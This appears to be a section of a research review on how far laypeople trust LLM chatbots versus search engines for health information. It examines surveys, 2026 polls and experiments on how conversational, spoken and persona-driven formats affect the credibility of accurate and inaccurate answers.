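### Regular users who trusted both

In *Laypeople's Use of and Attitudes Toward Large Language Models and Search Engines* (2025), Mendel, Singh and colleagues surveyed people about tools they already used. In February 2024, they asked 2,002 US members of Prolific, a website for paid research participants, where they looked for health information. About 96% used search engines and 32% used LLMs. The researchers then invited people who used both to a longer survey and kept 281 responses, mostly from people who used ChatGPT and Google.

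Participants rated LLMs and search engines from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Ratings for trustworthiness (*P* = 0.56) and ease of use did not differ significantly between the two. Participants found LLMs less useful than search engines for health questions and possibly less relevant to their needs, though the difference in relevance was not significant (*P* = 0.07). They also saw LLMs as less biased and less beneficial to advertisers, and LLM answers left them with fewer negative feelings. LLMs seemed more human to 57% of participants, and search engines did to 11%.

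The survey's failure to find a difference in trust is much harder to blame on a small sample. With 281 people, it would almost certainly have detected a difference as large as the one Sun and colleagues found, relative to how much people varied. A much smaller difference could exist, so the result does not show that trust was exactly equal.

The last finding is some evidence against the idea that people trust chatbots because they seem human. Most of these users thought LLMs seemed more human, but on average they did not trust them more. Human-like qualities could still have raised trust if something else lowered it by a similar amount.

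A second survey also found similar levels of trust. In *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 Prolific members from several countries in May 2024. Participants rated the health information from each source they had used in the past year, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median trustworthiness rating was 4 for both LLM chatbots and search engines.

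The median was also 4 for health websites, health apps, voice assistants, patient forums and social media, which suggests that the measure was too coarse to separate them. A median on a five-point scale can stay the same even if many more people choose "strongly agree" for one source than for another. Only 63 participants had used an LLM chatbot for health, and people rated only the sources they had chosen to use, so anyone who avoided ChatGPT because they distrusted it would not have lowered its score. The survey therefore gives only weak support to Mendel and colleagues. Yun and Bickmore also asked whether people checked and followed the advice, and those answers did differ between sources.

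### Do two kinds of trust cancel out?

Mendel and colleagues suggest that their participants trusted LLMs and search engines in different ways. Cognitive trust depends on whether a source seems accurate and competent, and affective trust on whether it seems to serve the user's interests. On their account, search engines gained cognitive trust because people found them more useful and relevant, but lost affective trust because people thought they served advertisers. The two effects then offset each other, leaving overall trust about equal.

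The interviews in the laboratory study make this somewhat plausible. Participants criticised ChatGPT for missing and invented references, which is a complaint about competence, and Google for its commercial content. But they still rated ChatGPT higher than Google, so the two kinds of doubt did not balance out for them.

Mendel and colleagues did not test the explanation, and say that future work could analyse each dimension of trust. They compared average ratings of usefulness, bias and trust, which can't show whether one affected another. A better test would compare individual participants. If the explanation is right, those who found the two tools equally useful but thought Google was far more beholden to advertisers should have trusted LLMs more. Those who thought the tools equally beholden to advertisers but found Google more useful should have trusted Google more. If neither pattern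 appeared, the explanation would be wrong.

It is also unclear which kind of trust some of the ratings measure. Mendel and colleagues treat the benefit to advertisers as a matter of affective trust, but a page that promotes a sponsor's pill may also be inaccurate. Byeon and colleagues, for example, counted bias as part of the credibility of information. If people thought search results were biased and therefore less accurate, then LLMs also had an advantage in cognitive trust, and their lower usefulness would have had to offset that too.

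Yun and Bickmore's participants gave chatbots the same median ratings as search engines for accuracy, usefulness and trust. This suggests that people may not have seen chatbots as less competent, in which case chatbots would not have needed an advantage elsewhere to be trusted equally. The medians are too coarse to settle this, and Yun and Bickmore did not ask about advertisers.

A simpler possibility is that people disagree about which to trust more. If a third of users trust ChatGPT more, a third trust Google more and the rest trust both equally, the average difference in trust will be close to zero even if no individual has mixed feelings. The distribution of users' differences in trust would show whether this is the case, and would be more useful than the average to anyone designing a health service.

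If this explanation is correct, a chatbot that began to carry advertising would lose trust even if its answers stayed the same, and one that added reliable references would gain trust. Researchers could test this by varying the advertising and references and asking participants about the chatbot's competence and motives separately.

### Why the studies disagree

The four comparisons differ in almost every respect that might affect trust.

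| Study | Chatbot | Participants | When they rated it | Trust compared with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bickmore and colleagues | Scripted animated character | 89 people, nearly all with cancer | Soon after using one tool | Higher, but not significantly |
| Sun and colleagues | GPT-4 without web search | 21 people, mostly under 25 | Right after using each tool | Higher |
| Mendel and colleagues | Mostly ChatGPT, early 2024 | 281 people who used both tools | From memory | No significant difference |
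| Yun and Bickmore | Several LLM chatbots, 2023 to 2024 | 297 people, 63 of them chatbot users | From memory | Same median |

Chatbots did better when people had just used them. This was also true in the Jennifer trial, where participants rated each tool straight after using it. Someone who has just read a clear answer has had little chance to discover a mistake in it. A person looking back over a year may remember a bad answer, a doctor who disagreed or a news story about invented references. People have also had decades to get used to the failures of search engines.

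The difference between rating an answer and rating a tool doesn't fully explain why the laboratory results differ from those of Mendel and colleagues, who asked about tools in general. Participants in the laboratory gave ChatGPT higher ratings as a tool as well. They did so a few minutes after reading three of its answers, so they may have been judging mostly those answers. The amount of other experience people draw on when they rate a tool seems to explain the difference better.

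General ratings of ChatGPT tend to be moderate. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT*, a trial published in 2025, 592 people who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months rated their trust in its advice at an average of 3.00 out of 5. That is well below the 4.05 that people in the laboratory gave to information they had just read. The questions and samples also differed, so the timing of the ratings explains only part of this gap, if any.

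The chatbots also differed. Everyone in the laboratory used GPT-4, which at the time was available in ChatGPT only to paying subscribers. Most of the people surveyed in early 2024 were probably remembering the weaker free version. In Yun and Bickmore's survey, only 26 of the 230 people who had used ChatGPT for any purpose had tried the paid version. If GPT-4 gave better answers, the laboratory participants may have had good reason to trust it more. This explanation is at least as plausible as the one about memory, and the studies can't separate the two.

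Differences between the participants are a less convincing explanation, because the surveys covered people who had already chosen to ask LLMs about their health, which should have favoured LLMs even more strongly. Young people's enthusiasm for new technology might explain some of the laboratory result, since participants who trusted technology more in general also tended to trust ChatGPT's information more. But although younger people are more likely to use chatbots for health, younger users don't seem to trust them much more than older users do. *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* (Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues, 2026), a national US survey, found that similar shares of younger and older chatbot users considered the information accurate.

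Trust probably depends partly on the task. Mendel and colleagues' participants used LLMs and search engines about equally for questions about symptoms and treatments, but were more likely to use search engines for administrative questions. A 2024 chatbot without current web access would have been a poor way to find a clinic's opening hours. When people rate search engines in general, they may be thinking partly of their usefulness for such practical tasks, which the laboratory study left out.

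People may also trust each tool for a different part of the same task. *Blending Queries and Conversations* (2025) studied participants who had both a chat system and a web search engine for health questions. They usually switched from search to chat to get better or more relevant information, and from chat to search mostly to verify what they had read. Someone who uses the tools this way might rate both as trustworthy but rely on web search to confirm the answer, and a single question about trust would not show this difference.

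Researchers could test how much timing matters by asking the same people to rate both tools right after using them and again some months later. If the chatbot's advantage faded as people gained experience, the laboratory result would reflect a first impression. If it lasted, the difference between the models would become the more likely explanation.

### What the 2026 polls add

National polls can show whether the findings of these small studies hold for the wider public. But most of these polls measure how much people trust AI for health, not whether they trust it more than web search. Someone who reports a fair amount of trust in a chatbot may still trust a search engine more.

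Use has grown. KFF, a US health policy research organisation, found in 2024 that 17% of adults used AI chatbots for health information at least once a month. By May 2026, its figure for AI tools and chatbots was 29%. Estimates of the total number of users vary with the question asked. In a Gallup survey from November 2025, only 16% named AI as one of their sources of medical information. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reported in June 2026 that 34% said they had used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A list of reasons helps people remember occasional uses, so the difference between the Gallup and Pew figures doesn't mean that use doubled in seven months.

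People who use AI for health trust it far more than people who don't. In a poll from February and March 2026, KFF (2026) found that 69% of those who had used it for physical health advice trusted AI tools "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of non-users. Pasquini and colleagues, who surveyed 5,111 adults for Pew in October 2025, found a similar pattern among users. Of people who often got health information from chatbots, 45% said it was extremely or very accurate, compared with 13% of those who got it less often.

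Using a chatbot may build trust, or people who already trust AI may be more likely to use one. Each of these polls questioned people only once, so the results don't show which explanation is right. Either way, a study of chatbot users will overestimate the public's trust.

A poll by Gallup and West Health, a health care nonprofit, seems to contradict the 69% figure. The poll covered more than 5,500 adults between October and December 2025 (HealthDay, 2026). Among people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days, 33% trusted the information, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither, according to Gallup. Only 4% strongly trusted it.

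Most of the contradiction may come from the wording. West Health-Gallup's *Trust in accuracy of AI-generated health information* lists "neither trust nor distrust" as a possible answer. A lukewarm user could choose that option but might well tell KFF that they trusted AI "a fair amount". If everyone in the neutral group were counted as trusting AI, trust in the West Health-Gallup poll would rise to 66%, close to KFF's figure. Both polls are consistent with most users having some trust in AI and few having a great deal. West Health also reported that 11% of recent users in the same poll said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe.

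Pew's October 2025 survey comes closest to measuring relative trust, because it asked about the accuracy of several sources. Among people who got health information from each source, 18% called the information from chatbots extremely or very accurate, compared with 65% for health care providers, 48% for major health websites such as WebMD and 7% for social media. Users rated chatbots and health websites about equally easy to understand (41% and 42%), so the difference in perceived accuracy was not just a general dislike of chatbots.

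This survey also suggests that Yun and Bickmore may have missed large differences in trust by reporting medians, since their participants gave health websites and social media the same trust score. But it does not show that people trust search engines more than chatbots. Pew's list did not include search engines, which can lead to the Mayo Clinic or to a stranger's social media post. The survey compared chatbots with some of the best-known pages that a search might find.

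Surveys that ask ChatGPT users to compare it with other sources have produced very different results. In *Characterizing the Adoption and Experiences of Users of Artificial Intelligence–Generated Health Information* (2024), 63% of people who used ChatGPT for health information considered it better than other online sources. In *Comparing Perceptions of ChatGPT Use in Health Attitude Contexts* (2026), only 20.6% of 194 users found it more beneficial than other health information sources. ChatGPT is more likely to be rated higher when it is compared only with online sources, since "other health information sources" can include doctors. The samples also differed, as everyone in the 2024 survey already used ChatGPT for health information, and 40% did so at least two or three times a week. Even so, 68% of them suspected that some of the information they received was inaccurate.

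Usage also provides indirect evidence of trust. In July 2026, YouGov found that 24% of US adults turned first to a search engine for health information and 8% to an AI tool. In KFF's March poll, 68% had used a search engine for health advice in the past year, about twice the share who had used AI. Habit and convenience explain some of this. When KFF asked AI users for their major reasons, 65% said they wanted quick information or support, while 18% said they considered it at least as reliable as a provider's advice. People may choose a chatbot because it is fast, without trusting it more than the alternatives.

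People's confidence in their ability to judge chatbot answers has risen along with use. In 2024, 56% of adults told KFF they were not confident they could tell true from false information from AI chatbots. In May 2026, 56% said they were confident they could do so for health information. The change in wording may explain part of the shift. Among people who used AI for health at least monthly, 69% were confident. These figures measure how well people think they can judge a chatbot's answers, which may have little to do with how well they actually do.

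Trust in AI and trust in search are also becoming harder to separate in polls. In an April 2025 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of more than 1,600 US adults, 63% considered AI-generated health information somewhat or very reliable, but only 8% chose "very". Nearly two-thirds of those who were likely to look up health questions online had seen AI-generated responses. Some of them may never have opened a chatbot. Someone who looks up a symptom on Google and reads only the AI summary may tell a pollster that they used a search engine, even though a language model wrote the answer they trusted.

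## If the words are the same, does a conversational format make them more believable?

Sun and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT with Google couldn't separate the effect of the format from that of the wording. Researchers can isolate the format by randomly assigning people to read the same text as either a web page or a chatbot's reply. The wording then can't explain a difference in the ratings.

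This method also allows a fair comparison of the trust gap, because both formats contain the same mistakes. But it measures only the effect of presentation and leaves out much of what makes a chatbot conversational. A real chatbot answers the exact question, uses what the person said earlier and can explain its answers.

### An encyclopedia page, a typing chatbot and a talking speaker

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) reports two online experiments with 1,222 adults in the UK, run in June and October 2023. The researchers preregistered both, recording their predictions and planned analysis in advance. Each participant saw one of three formats, chosen at random: a page that looked like Wikipedia, a screen recording of ChatGPT typing out its answer, or a video of an Alexa speaker reading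 the answer aloud.

The first experiment used six questions, about appendicitis, the risks of hookah smoking, the number of bones in the body, the Titanic, Slovenia and what to do if you meet a wolf. The second dropped the questions about wolves and bones, which had produced odd ratings. The researchers based the accurate answers on Wikipedia and other trustworthy sources, then made a second version of each with two to four errors. Each participant got accurate answers to half the questions and inaccurate answers to the rest.

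Some of the errors were contradictions, which people could catch without knowing the subject. *Before buying a voice assistant for Christmas, you should worry about misinformation* (Utz, 2024) describes one in the appendicitis text, which listed the common symptoms and then stated that about 80% of people do not have the typical symptoms. To catch this error, people need to compare the two sentences. Another contradiction was in the wolf text, which advised making loud noises in order not to be noticed.

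After each answer, participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable it was. In both experiments, they found accurate answers more credible than inaccurate ones, and spoken answers more credible than the encyclopedia page. Spoken answers also scored higher than the chatbot text in the first experiment, but not significantly higher in the second. The format also affected the gap in trust between accurate and inaccurate answers.

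| Formats compared | Trust gap in experiment 1 | Trust gap in experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech and encyclopedia page | Smaller for speech (*p* < 0.001) | Smaller for speech (*p* = 0.008) |
| Chatbot text and encyclopedia page | No significant difference (*p* = 0.21) | Smaller for chatbot text (*p* = 0.029) |
| Speech and chatbot text | Smaller for speech (*p* = 0.02) | No significant difference (*p* = 0.67) |

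The evidence about speech is fairly strong, since listeners were worse than readers of static text at telling accurate information from inaccurate information in both experiments. The evidence about chatbot text is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, people detected inaccuracies better in static text than in either conversational format, but the difference between static text and chatbot text was significant only in the second experiment. Anderl and colleagues predicted that difference before running the experiment, which makes a fluke less likely, though a *p* value of 0.029 is still modest support.

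The effects of format were not large, and accuracy mattered more. Setting other factors aside, format explained about 11% of the variation in credibility in the first experiment and 3% in the second, while accuracy explained 22% and 6%. The effect of format on the trust gap explained 3% and 2%.

The reputations of ChatGPT, Alexa and Wikipedia don't seem to explain the results. In the second experiment, about half the participants saw unbranded versions, such as a generic chatbot or encyclopedia. Removing the brands made almost no difference to credibility (*p* = 0.97) and did not significantly change the effect of format.

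At the end of the study, Anderl and colleagues asked participants how trustworthy they found information from each kind of source in general. Participants rated online encyclopedias highest, and chatbots and voice assistants did not differ significantly from each other. This reversed the pattern in their ratings of the answers themselves. The comparison was exploratory and used a single question, but it is a reason to interpret the surveys in the previous section cautiously. People may report little trust in chatbots in general and still find a particular chatbot answer convincing.

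### A smart speaker against a search result

*Is Hearing Really Believing?* (Gaiser and Utz, 2023) reports two experiments that resembled web search more than an encyclopedia page does. The experiments had 399 and 398 participants in Germany, who got answers from an invented product called Yoursearch. Some read each answer as a single search result, and others heard a smart speaker read out the same words.

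The questions covered plain facts, health risks such as those of e-cigarettes, and what to do in situations such as a nosebleed. Some answers were wrong, including one that recommended feeding a wolf. The researchers also varied the "sponsor", the website credited with the information. Some answers credited a reputable sponsor, such as an official authority, some credited a less reputable one, such as a lifestyle magazine, and some credited none.

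On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the spoken answers slightly more credible than the written ones (5.66 vs. 5.44 in the first experiment and 5.75 vs. 5.54 in the second). Most of this difference came from the wrong answers, which scored about 0.3 points higher in speech in both experiments. Accurate answers scored only about 0.1 points higher, which could easily be due to chance.

The trust gap was therefore smaller for speech, at 0.36 points instead of 0.57 in the first experiment and 0.31 instead of 0.50 in the second, according to Gaiser and Utz's statistical models. Speech reduced the gap by more than a third each time, though the confidence intervals range from a very small reduction to more than half. The second experiment was a preregistered repeat of the first, so their agreement is stronger evidence than either result alone.

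The findings about missing sources were less consistent across the two experiments. In the first, people who read an answer with no source rated it almost as low as one from a poor source (5.37 and 5.30, compared with 5.65 for a reputable source). People who heard the unsourced answer rated it as highly as one from a reputable source. In the second experiment, both listeners and readers gave unsourced answers high ratings. Utz's article presents readers' lower ratings of unsourced answers as a result of both experiments, but they appeared only in the first.

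Gaiser and Utz expected people who cared more about a topic to be better at noticing errors in text about it. In the first experiment, however, accuracy affected their ratings less than other people's. The researchers suggest that the participants who cared more may have skimmed the text because they thought they already knew the answer. Someone who has lived with a condition for years might do the same, but rating a question as relevant to one's life is very different from worrying about a symptom.

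### Why one experiment found no difference

*Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (Huschens, Briesch and colleagues, 2023) seems to contradict these results. The researchers showed 606 people four short texts in one of three interfaces: a ChatGPT window, a Wikipedia page or plain text on a bare background. The median trustworthiness rating was 4.25 out of 5 in all three. Ratings of competence, which included accuracy, were nearly identical.

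The sample was large enough to detect a fairly small effect, so chance is not the most likely explanation for finding none. Anderl and colleagues suggest that the ChatGPT version did not feel much like a conversation, because participants saw a still image instead of watching text appear on the screen.

A more important difference may be that the texts Huschens and colleagues used, on the Academy Awards, Canada, malware and the US Senate, contained no major errors that the researchers could find. Gaiser and Utz also found little effect of format when answers were accurate. If a conversational format mainly makes people miss mistakes, an experiment using texts without mistakes should show almost no effect. Huschens and colleagues also asked two comprehension questions after each text, which probably made people read more carefully than they would at home.

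Their experiment is more informative about writing style. Wikipedia's editors wrote half the texts and ChatGPT wrote the other half, and each kind appeared in every interface. People found ChatGPT's writing clearer and more engaging and read it faster, but they did not find it more trustworthy or competent. Clear prose may make a chatbot more pleasant to use without making accurate information more believable.

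### Two newer experiments on health

An experiment published in November 2026 used only health claims. Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero (2026), in *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums*, showed 405 people in Poland four texts as online articles, ChatGPT conversations or forum posts. Two texts were true according to a fact-checking service. One stated that vitamin C supplements don't prevent infections, and the other that a warm foot bath can help reduce a fever, though the evidence for this is limited. The false texts promoted urine therapy and claimed that 80% of people with high blood pressure don't need medication.

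| Average credibility (1 to 5) | True texts | False texts | Trust gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Forum post | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format made no significant difference to how credible people found the true texts, but they found the false ones more credible in a ChatGPT conversation than in an article. The gap in trust was about half as large. These results fit Gaiser and Utz's findings and the lack of a difference in Huschens and colleagues' experiment. They also suggest that the effect doesn't depend on moving text, because all three formats were still images.

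Forum posts did even worse than ChatGPT, so the effect can't depend entirely on trust in machines. Experience with chatbots didn't seem to protect people either, since among those who saw the ChatGPT version, more frequent users of language models gave about the same ratings as everyone else.

Some details of the design make the size of the effect uncertain. The article had a photograph, and the forum post had a username that hinted at health expertise, so the formats differed in more than their conversational layout. The researchers also excluded 49 people who could not say which format they had seen, which left 118 people in the forum group and 141 and 146 in the others. Excluding people after they have seen the material can undo some of the benefit of random assignment. The study also used only two false texts, so an unusual reaction to one of them could have a large effect on the results.

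In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chat that unfolds gradually is more convincing than the same information shown all at once. In February 2024, 1,059 people in Germany read about nanoparticles in sunscreen. Some saw a chat with typing indicators, and others saw a complete text under headings. The stated source was either a chatbot or a human scientist.

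People rated the gradual chat as more objective, its source as more trustworthy, and its information as more credible. The researchers had expected the chat to seem less objective, because they thought a human-like conversation would weaken the impression of an impartial machine. The chat's effect on perceived objectivity did not differ significantly between the chatbot and the scientist. Overall, people trusted the scientist more.

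All the sunscreen information was correct, so this experiment shows that a chat can sometimes make accurate information more believable too, but not whether the trust gap changed. The static version also had headings where the other had a dialogue, so the moving text may not be the only cause.

### Why people may miss more errors

If a conversational format made everything seem more believable, ratings of true and false texts should rise together. If it made people read or listen less critically, ratings should rise mainly for the false texts, since careful reading of an accurate text turns up few problems. The Polish results and those of Gaiser and Utz fit the second pattern better. The true texts in the Polish experiment scored only about 3 out of 5, so they had room to rise. The sunscreen experiment is the main evidence for a more general increase in trust.

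Listeners miss errors partly because they have to remember the previous sentence, while a reader puzzled by the appendicitis text can look back at it. Text that appears gradually, as if being typed, may cause a milder version of the same problem because readers have to wait for the rest of the answer. This would explain why results for chatbot text sometimes fell between those for speech and the encyclopedia page. But it can't explain the Polish result, because people could reread a still image of a chat as easily as an article.

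None of these experiments directly tested the effect of rereading. A researcher could test it by giving some listeners a transcript, or by showing some readers a chatbot's answer all at once and others the same answer word by word. Anderl and colleagues asked people how much mental effort they had put in and found no significant difference between the formats. This is slight evidence against the idea that conversation makes people put in less effort, although people may not be good at judging their own effort.

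The loss of source clues is easier to separate from the other explanations because Gaiser and Utz varied the source within each format. Speech had a larger advantage over text when no source was given than when the answer named a reputable source, where the advantage was small and not statistically significant in either experiment. Part of the effect of speech may therefore come from listeners failing to notice that a source is missing, and naming a source might remove much of the effect. The weaker result in the second experiment makes this less certain.

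A general warning is unlikely to replace a specific source. In a separate experiment with 508 people, Greussing and colleagues added a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. The notice did not significantly affect trust in the chatbot or the credibility of its information. When asked about the notice later, 55% of participants failed the question, but excluding them did not change the result much.

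People may also take smooth delivery as a sign of quality. Psychologists call the ease of taking in a message "processing fluency," and easier messages tend to seem truer. In Anderl and colleagues' experiments, people who found the answers easier to understand rated them as more credible. But participants overall found speech harder to understand than either kind of text and still believed it more than the encyclopedia page, so ease of understanding can't explain speech's advantage.

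A confident manner may matter more than ease. *Voice and Choice*, a study of a virtual health assistant for colorectal cancer screening, compared an ordinary synthetic voice with one altered to sound more expert and confident. People rated the assistant's information as more accurate with the altered voice (4.19 out of 5, compared with 4.05). The difference is small, but it shows that sound alone can affect how accurate people think medical information is.

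People may also apply social habits to a conversational format. They usually assume that someone answering their question is trying to tell the truth, and they seldom ask a friend for references. In Anderl and colleagues' experiments, both the chatbot and the speaker gave people a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being than the encyclopedia did, and people who felt this more strongly also found the answers more credible. But the researchers measured this feeling without varying it independently, so believing the answers could have caused the feeling. Accounting for it, along with fluency and enjoyment, did not substantially reduce the effect of format.

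These habits can make people more alert. In *Conversational technology and reactions to withheld information*, people judged how likely they were to eat at a restaurant after getting information about it in a conversation or in a listing like those on the review site Yelp. When the restaurant's inspection grade was withheld, people were more likely to mention it in the conversational version, and more so when the conversation included a pause. An evasive reply is easier to notice than an empty line in a table. A chatbot that openly declined to answer might therefore make people wary, but a fluent wrong answer gives no such warning.

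### How far this applies to health searches

Apart from the two newer experiments, most of the material was not medical. The only health topics in both of Anderl and colleagues' experiments were appendicitis and hookah smoking, and Huschens and colleagues used none. People may read more carefully when a mistake could hurt them, or they may be too anxious to read carefully.

Participants also watched or read somebody else's exchange, so they couldn't choose the questions or ask a follow-up when a sentence seemed odd. Anderl and colleagues argue that a real conversation would probably strengthen the effect, because it would feel more like dealing with another being. This is plausible, but a live chatbot also lets doubtful users question what it says. Experiments with real conversations would have to let the wording vary, which would bring back the problem of unequal answers.

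None of the experiments compared a chatbot with a full page of search results. An encyclopedia page and a single search result each present one account, so neither shows people where sites disagree. A full results page might help people catch errors they would miss in a single text, but it might also expose them to worse sources, as happened when people searched for false news stories.

Search pages and chatbots have also become more alike since 2023. The same words in an AI Overview and a ChatGPT answer with links would look fairly similar, with sources beside the text in both, so the format might matter less than it did in these experiments. Spoken answers are still different, because someone listening while cooking or driving can't easily look back at a sentence or open a link.

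## Do human-like features raise trust, and is the added trust deserved?

A chatbot's name, voice, friendly manner or job title may affect how much people trust it, even if its advice stays the same.

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their colleagues at Stanford University argued that people apply social habits to computers, mostly without thinking about it. In one of their experiments, people who had just used a computer program rated it more favorably when they did so on the same computer than on a different one. People are polite in the same way when they evaluate someone face to face. The participants denied being polite to the computer.

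Chatbot users show similar habits. *Designing Around Stigma* (Shahnawaz, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 young women in Pakistan who used a menstrual health chatbot for two weeks. One woman greeted the chatbot with "peace be upon you" and told it she was giving it five stars, although it had no rating feature.

The theory predicts that people will respond socially to a human-like chatbot, but not that they will always trust it. People distrust many humans, such as pushy salespeople. The effect of a human-like feature should therefore depend on the kind of person it suggests.

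People who find ChatGPT more human-like tend to trust it more. In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) surveyed 173 US users about searching for information. The 113 who used both ChatGPT and Google daily rated ChatGPT 4.30 out of 5 for trustworthiness and 3.97 for human-like qualities. The 60 who used Google daily but ChatGPT less often gave it 3.47 and 3.03. Daily ChatGPT users were also more willing to prefer it for being human-like "despite incorrect or misleading information" (3.52 compared with 2.72).

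This doesn't show that human-likeness causes trust, because people who like ChatGPT may use it more and rate it higher on everything. Mendel and colleagues surveyed regular users, who found LLMs more human than search engines but didn't trust them more. The Jennifer trial can't test this either, because it didn't measure how human the chatbot seemed. Experiments that change the human-like features provide better evidence.

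### Voices and robots

The lead researcher of the laboratory comparison between ChatGPT and Google also tested whether people trust the same LLM more when it has a voice or a body. In *Trust by Interface*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2024) connected GPT-4 to a chat page, an Amazon Echo speaker and a home-made talking robot. Sixteen people asked each one three health questions, with any follow-ups they liked, and rated how much they trusted the information after every question.

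Participants trusted the text interface most and the robot least. Only the difference between those two was statistically significant (*p* = 0.024), and it would not be under a strict correction for three comparisons, which requires a value below 0.017. The difference between text and speech could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.63). The data therefore do not fully support the abstract's conclusion that people trusted text more than both other interfaces.

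In the much larger experiments with smart speakers, by contrast, people found spoken answers more credible than written ones. Participants in those experiments used only one format, whereas these 16 people tried all three and could notice what speech lacked. In interviews, they said they could go back over a written answer, compare it with earlier ones and work out what to ask next. Many were also used to reading about health online. Someone might believe a spoken answer when it is the only one available and still prefer to read.

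The robot's poor results suggest that a physical body doesn't automatically raise trust. They provide little evidence about lifelike faces, because the robot couldn't move its body and few people had used anything like it. There is little evidence about faces overall. The animated character that helped cancer patients find clinical trials had a face, but it differed from the search page in too many other ways to isolate the face's effect.

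### Warmth and competence

Psychologists often divide first impressions into warmth (how friendly and well-meaning someone seems) and competence (how capable they seem). Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*. Each of 58 people had 18 short exchanges with a chatbot running on Google's Gemini 2.0. Hidden instructions set the chatbot's warmth and competence each to low, medium or high. The topics were biology, US history, healthy living and relationships.

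Raising warmth from low to high made the chatbot seem more human by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, but raised trust by only 0.6. Raising competence increased trust by 2.3 points and had no significant effect on how human the chatbot seemed. Trust rose when warmth went from low to medium, but did not rise further when it went from medium to high.

A second group of 57 people used chatbots that varied in two kinds of empathy. People rated their trust about half a point higher when the chatbot seemed to understand their state of mind. When it seemed to share their feelings, they found it more human but did not trust it significantly more. How human a chatbot seems is therefore partly separate from how much people trust it, which fits the survey by Mendel and colleagues.

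The large effect of competence is partly reassuring, because an incoherent answer deserves less trust. But the instructions changed the content of the replies as well as their manner, and Kadambi and colleagues didn't compare trust in right and wrong answers. Most participants were students, and the average age was under 21.

### Careful, friendly, excitable or anxious

Byeon and colleagues tested personality in more detail. They had GPT-4 answer three questions, about sights in Iceland, a spaghetti recipe and the plot of a film, then rewrite each answer to express a high or low level of one personality trait. The 190 participants read screenshots and rated how credible the information was.

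| Trait | High level (1 to 7) | Low level (1 to 7) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness (careful, organised) | 5.57 | 3.85 | Yes |
| Agreeableness (kind, supportive) | 4.83 | 3.81 | Yes |
| Openness (curious, imaginative) | 4.87 | 5.06 | No |
| Extraversion (talkative, energetic) | 4.71 | 5.34 | Yes |
| Neuroticism (anxious, tense) | 4.58 | 5.20 | Yes |

The outgoing chatbot was less credible, although the researchers had expected the opposite. This effect was weaker in a combined analysis of all five traits (*p* = 0.06). The anxious chatbot kept adding "okay?" and "right?" and expressed worry about each step of the recipe. Participants in the laboratory comparison with Google also distrusted hesitant answers.

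The largest effect, for conscientiousness, partly reflects differences in content. GPT-4 had instructions to keep the facts the same, but the careful version of the recipe gave exact quantities, timings and alternative ingredients, while the careless one called for "a few cloves" of garlic. Readers had good reason to find the careful version more useful. In the comparison for agreeableness, the disagreeable chatbot was dismissive about the film. People may have been marking it down for rudeness, in which case adding warmth to an ordinary polite chatbot would have a much smaller effect.

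None of these questions was about health, and the researchers planted no errors, so the experiment can't show whether a careful manner would make a wrong dose more convincing. A precise-looking number seems likely to have that effect.

Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026), in *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, had 57 people in the EU and UK click through a prepared conversation about coffee and heart health in July 2025. One version was friendly, with jokes, emojis and informal language, and the other was scientific, with statistics and technical terms. Both gave the same facts, and one of the three replies contained a mistake that a reader could catch by opening the linked sources.

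The persona made no significant difference to trust, to how often people agreed with the chatbot, or to how many questions they got right afterwards. The study found no evidence that friendliness alone makes people believe a chatbot more, but with fewer than 30 people in each group on average, it could have missed a moderate effect.

The results on source checking are harder to interpret. Degachi and colleagues report that people visited the source pages more often with the friendly persona, but that people with low health literacy opened more links with the scientific one. The researchers suggest that these readers may have found the technical language hard and looked for help. If so, plainer language would make the chatbot easier to use but remove a reason to check it.

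These findings about checking need confirmation. Two-thirds of participants clicked no links, while four people loaded source pages more than 20 times each. This spread is wider than the statistical model assumes, which makes its *p* values too small. The model also had 18 coefficients for only 57 people, 17 of whom had low health literacy.

### Calling a chatbot a nurse

A professional title is an easy way to suggest competence. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested one on 1,502 US adults in July 2025. Participants read advice to fictional patients about chest pain, lowering cholesterol and freezing eggs to preserve fertility. The researchers attributed the advice to a registered nurse answering through an online portal, an "AI nurse" trained on medical data, or ChatGPT.

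| Average rating | Human nurse | "AI nurse" | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credibility of the advice (1 to 5) | 3.53 | 3.13 | 3.21 |
| Patient should follow it (1 to 4) | 3.36 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| Competence of the source (1 to 7) | 5.60 | 4.82 | 4.88 |

The first two rows cover the advice on cholesterol and chest pain. The human nurse scored significantly higher on every measure, and the two AI systems did not differ significantly on any. People apparently trust the title of nurse because the person who holds it is normally trained and licensed. The researchers also point out that ChatGPT is familiar, which may have made up for its lack of a medical label.

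Participants who agreed with statements such as "I understand my health better than most doctors do" did tend to rate the AI nurse as more competent. The correlation was weak (0.18) and the analysis was exploratory, but the result suggests that a medical label could attract people who avoid doctors and so have nobody to correct the chatbot's mistakes.

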